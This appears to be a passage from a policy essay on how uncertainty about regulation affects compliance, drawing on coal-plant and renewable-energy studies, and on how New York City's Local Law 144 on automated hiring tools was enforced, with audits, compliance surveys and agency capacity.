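Early news about the rule's future raised the owners' expected profits by $1.39 billion, or 2.1 percent. About half of this came from spending less on controls and about half from spending less on closures. The early news also left an average of 131 coal generators running in 2016 instead of 127. Sulphur dioxide emissions over 30 years would rise by 52.5 million pounds, or 6.6 percent. At the EPA's estimates of the damage, that would cost people living near the plants between $652 million and $1.776 billion. The low figure is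 about half of the owners' gain, and the high figure is more than that gain.

Uncertainty about a pollution rule can, surprisingly, reduce pollution by leading owners to close generators they might otherwise have kept. The researchers give a simplified example in which controls cost $200 million and a court has a 50 percent chance of upholding the rule. The owner of a generator worth $50 million without the rule must decide whether to keep it before the court rules. The expected cost of controls is $100 million, twice the generator's value, so the owner closes it. If the court had ruled first, the owner would have closed it only if the rule was upheld.

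The result reverses for a generator worth $150 million. The expected cost of $100 million is less than the generator's value, so an owner who must decide before the ruling keeps it running, while an owner who hears the ruling first closes it half the time. Knowing the ruling before deciding therefore keeps some weak plants open but leads some stronger ones to close. Cheap natural gas had made many coal plants weak between 2012 and 2016, so uncertainty about the rule pushed owners to permanently close plants they might have kept open.

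The direction of this result is more reliable than the amounts. The researchers estimate that complying with the federal rule cost $883 million per generator, in a sample whose average profit was about $17 million a year. At Dorsey's price, a scrubber for a generator of average size under the rule (246 megawatts) would cost about $78 million. The rule required more than a basic scrubber, but probably not equipment costing ten times as much. The researchers infer the cost from owners' reluctance to pay it, so the estimate may include other things that discouraged them. An error in this estimate would affect the $660 million in savings on controls, which comes from less than one generator on average avoiding them.

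Dorsey found that uncertainty about a rule led to more pollution, while Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that it led to less. Both can be right. Coal was profitable in 2005, so owners were choosing between installing a scrubber now and installing one later. By 2012, the most likely response to a strict rule was to close the plant. The studies also differed in what they compared. Dorsey's plants faced a lower chance of regulation than their neighbours did, while Gowrisankaran and colleagues' simulation held that chance fixed and changed only when people learned the outcome.

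Plants may also pollute more because they expect a rule to apply. The Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut power plants' carbon emissions, mainly by reducing the use of coal. In February 2016 the Supreme Court unexpectedly suspended it. *Short Circuited* (McKinley, 2025) found that coal plants' carbon dioxide emissions then fell by 7.7 percent compared with those of gas plants. McKinley's explanation is that owners who expected to close their plants had been running them harder, to use up machinery that would soon be worthless, and eased off once they no longer expected to close. The estimated cost to society was more than $22 billion a year.

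Anything else that hurt coal more than gas that winter would have produced a similar pattern in emissions. But McKinley also found that, after the suspension, expensive plants were less often run ahead of cheaper ones, even after adjusting for fuel prices, which supports the explanation. The EU's exemption for older high-risk AI systems could have a similar effect.

### When a state has reversed itself before

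The coal studies concern doubt about one rule. A legislature that often changes its laws may also make companies doubt rules that nobody has challenged. Evidence for this comes from renewable energy, where many US states have passed laws requiring electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from sources such as wind and sun.

Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Fabrizio found in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (2013) that companies invested less in response to renewable energy laws in the states that had repealed restructuring. In a preliminary presentation of the work, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), Fabrizio reported that average investment rose from 45 to 108 megawatts a year after the renewable law in those states, and from 28 to 204 in the others.

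The repealed laws were not about renewable energy, so investors apparently took a reversal on one law as a warning about another. Another result in the presentation supports this reading. The shortfall appeared in investment driven by the state's own renewable target, but not in investment driven by targets elsewhere in the region. If the eight states had just been bad places to build wind farms, both kinds of investment should have fallen short.

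The data cover only 49 states, eight of which reversed, so a few unusual states could still account for much of the difference. Holburn (2012) makes a similar comparison, but it is even weaker evidence because it covers only two places. Texas set a target of 5,880 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2015 and had far surpassed it by 2010. Ontario set a target of 2,700 megawatts by 2010 and reached barely half of it. Holburn attributes the gap partly to the greater risk that Ontario's rules would change, but accepts that economic and environmental differences may have contributed.

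Fabrizio's result suggests that companies that saw Colorado replace its act or the EU postpone its deadlines may prepare less for later AI laws, even if those laws never change.

### Companies that invested anyway

Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2007), in *Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Environmental Strategy*, studied German electricity companies as the EU introduced its carbon market, in which companies need permits for their emissions. The companies could not know how many permits they would get in later years. In theory, they should have waited to invest. The study confirmed that they intended to wait, but many then invested anyway.

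The final version of *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) covers companies responsible for 80 percent of German power generation and traces their early investments to three motives: securing something valuable before competitors did, combining the investment with something they already had or were already doing, and responding to outside pressure, such as public expectations about the climate. The 2007 version adds that uncertainty can speed up an investment if a company expects the rules to suddenly become more or less predictable.

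These findings come from case studies, which are good at revealing motives but cannot measure how much more the companies would have invested under settled rules. Some companies may have delayed one project and hurried another, and *EU ETS and Investment Decisions* (Hoffmann, 2007) suggests something like this happened. The carbon market was a main driver of small investments that paid for themselves quickly but had only a limited effect on new power plants and research, so companies seem to have gone ahead with the investments they would not regret.

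Suppose that, in the numerical example, being ready a year early wins the company contracts worth 20. Preparing now then costs 80 + 60*p* on average, and waiting is cheaper only when *p*, the chance of replacement, is above 58 percent instead of 25. Preparing early may have similar benefits for a vendor of hiring software whose customers are nervous about lawsuits, a company that is rebuilding its product anyway and can add record-keeping cheaply, or one that expects every qualified auditor to be busy in the month before the deadline.

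Early compliance is therefore worthwhile when the rule is unlikely to change, when the work would still be useful after a change, or when being late is expensive. A legislature has some influence over all three. It can keep definitions the same when it amends a law, so that work based on them stays useful, and it can publish its guidance early enough that nobody gains much by waiting for it.

A legislature cannot promise never to amend a law, or at least not without giving something up. In the economic theory set out in *Providing Certainty* (2026), a government that wants a company to invest has to give up some of its ability to respond to what it learns later. If the government expects to learn a great deal, keeping that ability may be worth more than the lost investment. The paper cites an estimate, from a report commissioned by the International Chamber of Commerce, that policy uncertainty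 of all kinds reduced business investment by $202 billion in 2025, but it leaves open whether governments provide too little certainty or too much. Faster change in AI strengthens the case for keeping options open, so a legislature can honestly promise less.

### What managers said about AI rules

The closest thing to an experiment on AI itself is an online survey of more than a thousand American managers, reported in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed randomly chosen managers different proposals for regulating AI, then asked how important they thought various ethical issues were and whether they intended to adopt AI. Cuéllar later helped write the expert report behind California's SB 53.

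Managers who read about AI regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, and were less inclined to adopt AI, according to Larsen's summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* The first version of the study, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019), found a smaller drop in adoption when the rules were specific to an industry or came from a particular agency.

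The random assignment makes it likely that the information caused the difference, while none of the German case studies can establish cause. But the researchers measured intentions, and the German companies show that what a firm does can differ greatly from what it intends. They also ran the survey no later than 2019, before ChatGPT and the AI laws in California, Colorado and the EU. And they tested how managers respond to the prospect of regulation, not to doubt about whether a rule will last. A manager who adopts less AI because a rule is coming may be reacting to its cost, its likely effect on customers or learning that AI has risks.

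The newer studies collected in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* do not fill this gap, because much of the uncertainty they describe comes from vague wording. A better test would vary only the chance that a law is amended. Researchers could show some managers an AI law described as final and others the same law with a replacement bill pending, then ask how much each group would spend on compliance in the next six months.

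### From scrubbers to paperwork

A scrubber is built for one chimney, so its owner cannot resell it for anything close to what it cost. Complying with an AI law mostly takes staff time, which produces documents: a list of the company's AI systems, descriptions of their data, test reports, notices and contracts. Staff time cannot be resold either, but a company can often reuse the documents under a new rule, which makes the rework smaller than the 60 in the example.

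Some evidence also suggests that compliance spending is less sensitive to political uncertainty than investment in new capacity. *Corporate investment decisions under political uncertainty* found that firms invested 10.5 percent less in years with a state election. Uncertainty about the election held back capacity additions that were hard to reverse but had no effect on investment that did not expand capacity.

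AI companies with cheap paperwork may wait about as often as the coal plants did, but gain much less by it. Documents cost less to rework than scrubbers, and because they are also quicker to produce, rushing them costs less too. Suppose preparing now costs 100, rework costs only 10, and rushing later costs 103. Waiting is cheaper once the chance that the rule is replaced passes 30 percent, almost the same threshold as before. At a 50 percent chance, waiting saves the company 2 instead of 15. When a company waits, the people affected by its AI system still go without safeguards for just as long.

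Some AI duties resemble scrubber requirements because companies could waste the money they spend on compliance if the rule changes. Examples include retraining a model on cleaner data, building a system to check children's ages, and paying an outside body to certify a medical product. The coal evidence applies best to these duties, which are also the most likely to change how a product affects people. A legislature that keeps reopening its law should therefore expect companies to complete paperwork on time but delay changes to their products.

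Coal plant owners also knew roughly when their uncertainty would end, because a court was going to decide their case. Waiting is useful only if it will bring new information. An AI company waiting for a replacement bill, an agency's regulations and a possible federal override may find that legislators have raised a new question by the time one is settled. In that case, it does better to build a compliance system it can easily adjust than to keep waiting.

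The finding that uncertainty about a rule reduced pollution probably applies least to AI, because it depended on owners closing plants for good. An AI company that withdraws a chatbot or a hiring tool because it fears a rule can bring it back within days of the rule's defeat, so people are protected only while the company fears the rule. The company may also withdraw the product from one state and keep selling it everywhere else, which a power plant cannot do.

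The Dorsey and Gowrisankaran studies depended on sulphur dioxide measurements from every chimney and on some plants facing a rule whose future nobody doubted. An equivalent study of AI laws would need a count of harms, or at least of product changes, in places where the law stayed the same and places where it changed. Colorado and California could provide a comparison in January 2027, when similar duties start in both states but only Colorado's employers have seen their law postponed and replaced. The states could survey employers to compare how many are ready, which would be a crude version of Dorsey's method.

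## New York City's hiring-software law and the research on overloaded agencies

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city council passed it in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Three years later employers still had the same duties, and nobody could say whether the law had reduced discrimination. This record tests the assumption, made by those who want legislatures to wait, that a law left alone will start to work and show what it can achieve.

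### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using hiring software to screen job applicants, or employees being considered for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. At least ten business days before using the software, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualities the software assesses. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

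Most of the required audit is arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each racial, ethnic and sex group the software selects, then divides each share by that of the most selected group. The result is called an impact ratio. In one example from the city's rules, the software selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio for Black applicants is

(170 ÷ 390) / (412 ÷ 797) ≈ 0.84

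US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another example from the rules, software that rates people for "culture fit" puts 75 percent of Hispanic men above the median but only 25 percent of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the software without breaking this law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms that employers need not act on an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. The notice to applicants must explain how to ask for a different selection process,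 but the employer does not have to provide one.

### Two postponements and a narrow definition

The council passed the law under a "message of necessity" from the mayor, which let it skip the usual waiting period before a vote. The department then took more than ten months to publish draft rules, which came out 100 days before the law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023. After many comments, it issued a second draft on 23 December. SHRM (2023), an association of human resources managers, reported that the department postponed enforcement until 15 April and then until 5 July to leave time for the final rules. The law still took effect in January, so for six months employers had duties that the city was not enforcing.

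Employers that prepared on time lost some of their work. Because an audit is valid for only one year, one finished in December 2022 had less than six months left when enforcement began. The department's second draft also changed the calculation for scoring software, so an auditor who had followed the first draft might have had to start again.

The rules also determined how many employers the law would cover. The statute applies to software used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions.

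Suppose an employer bases its choice of candidates 40 percent on a software score, 40 percent on an interview and 20 percent on references. The law does not apply, because the score counts for no more than the interview. If the employer moves one percentage point from the interview to the score, the law requires an audit, a public summary and notices. Only the employer knows the weights, and it doesn't have to explain its reasoning to anyone.

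### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for the required documents as a job seeker might. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students spent up to 30 minutes checking each of 391 employers, and that the researchers verified 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

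These numbers are low, but they do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may send its notices by email, or have put its audit somewhere the students did not look. Or it may have done the audit and illegally kept the result to itself. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

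Wright and colleagues drew their sample from a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in an earlier search. They did not correct for this, so the 5 percent figure probably overstates how common published audits were. The list was also mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

The researchers then wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such software elsewhere but had avoided using it for jobs in New York in order to comply. This changed how the company treats applicants, but not necessarily for the better, since nobody has to audit the human recruiters who do the screening instead.

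Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with bad results may not be publishing them. Employers have good reason to withhold a bad audit, because it could help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the fine. The researchers calculate that the fine cannot exceed $547,500 a year.

More reports have appeared since. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 44 public reports covering 116 separate audits by early November 2024. The two teams searched differently, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Before the law there was hardly any public data of this kind, and auditors now have a market for their services. Both are modest achievements for a law meant to protect applicants. Few applicants would ever find the reports; the students clicked through an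 average of 19 pages per employer looking for an audit.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. Auditors phoned 311, the city's public helpline, with test complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

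The department had also checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies published the results. These were suspected violations, not proven ones, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences of opinion. The choice of companies matters even more, because the department took them from published lists of employers that had posted audits. It therefore checked employers that had tried to comply and none that had posted nothing.

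The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is hard to credit, because applicants rarely know that software rejected them, the few who complained were likely to have their complaints lost at the helpline, and the department did not look for violations itself. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law gave it no power to do so, but the state's auditors concluded that it could. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints.

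The department explained that it had been given a job it was not equipped to do. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the previous administration had provided no new resources to make up for this. California's Labor Commissioner estimated in 2025 that she would need at least $570,000 a year to enforce a similar bill. New York's department also had many other duties. In 2022 it proposed its penalties for Local Law 144 in the same notice as penalties for selling foie gras and for failing to show captions in cinemas.

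### When rules grow faster than agencies

Political scientists have studied this pattern in older fields of policy. *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues, 2024) covers environmental and social policy in 21 wealthy democracies over more than 40 years. It examines the burden-capacity gap, which is the difference between the number of policies that need implementing and the administrative capacity available to implement them. An agency's gap widens if it gets twice as many laws to apply but only a tenth more staff.

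They found that the gap is much smaller in some countries than in others. It is smaller where policymakers share responsibility for carrying out policy, and where the officials who apply it can easily get their concerns heard while it is being written. The number of policies is only a rough guide to workload, since one broad statute can take more effort than ten narrow ones. The finding comes from pollution control and welfare benefits, where agencies have had decades to learn the work. A new field like AI could be harder, because few officials know it.

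Knill, Steinebach and Zink studied European agencies that carry out environmental and social policy to learn why some overloaded agencies neglect their duties far more than others do. They concluded that neglect is more likely when politicians can easily blame the agency for failures, when the agency has no way to get more resources, and when its staff are not committed enough to the policy to make up the shortfall themselves.

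All three seem to fit New York. The council and mayor who passed the law have largely escaped criticism, while the department had to answer to the state's auditors. The law came with no funding. The department's commissioner describes AI and discrimination as outside its expertise, so its staff probably don't feel the law is theirs.

Officials who can't do everything can postpone a task, do it superficially or drop it. They usually handle complaints first, because somebody is waiting for an answer, and find it easiest to drop inspections that nobody asked for, because nobody will notice. The department treated Local Law 144 in much the same way. It waited for complaints, did a quick check of 32 companies and declined to search for violations. These priorities work worst for harms that victims can't see, which are the main reason to regulate hiring software.

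Overload does not explain everything, though. The city's technology office had agreed to help the department work out which software the law covers, and the department had a workbook for investigations. The auditors found that the department used neither the office's help nor the workbook when it checked the 32 companies. A larger staff might not have used the workbook either.

### What a new law does to an old one

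There is no clearly documented case in AI law of a new statute weakening an older one by taking its staff. Local Law 144 comes closest, since existing staff had to take on a new law with no extra money, but it seems to be enforcement of the new law that suffered. There is no evidence that the department did less to enforce its older laws as a result. An agency that has applied a law for years has trained staff, regular cases and a public that expects results, which all help protect that law when a new one is added.

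A new statute can instead provide the money and powers an older one lacked. California's Proposition 24, for example, created an agency to enforce the state's privacy act and guaranteed it $10 million a year. Passing a second law early can therefore help the first, if legislators use it to fund enforcement.

New York has since shown that a government can strengthen an old law without passing a new one. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has expanded the department's budget and staff, and that the department now has a research and analytics division for complex investigations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he was known for aggressive enforcement. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his plan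 for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

It is uncertain whether Local Law 144 will benefit from the department's new staff. In August 2026, DCWP's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that the department "will begin enforcement" in July 2023. The department's work this year has centred on prices, hidden fees and subscriptions, though the law firm WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among its concerns. The department is also getting new tasks as fast as it gets new staff. The council has banned personalised pricing, which uses a shopper's personal data to set prices, and the department has proposed its own rules on fees and AI chatbots.

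Other states have written their own laws on hiring software, which Cunningham and Witt (2026) compare with New York's in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell employees when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, but the state postponed the rules on how to do so, and they were still unfinished in mid-June. Connecticut's law, which starts in October 2027, borrows New York's general approach but drops the compulsory audit. If legislators there took New York's experience as proof that audits don't work, they read too much into it. Hardly anyone checks whether employers in the city did the audits, so its experience is little evidence of what audits would achieve if somebody did.

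WilmerHale notes that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. If that power extends to Local Law 144, he could ask 50 large employers that have posted nothing which hiring software they use and how much weight they give its scores. The answers would show, for the first time, how many of those employers the law covers.
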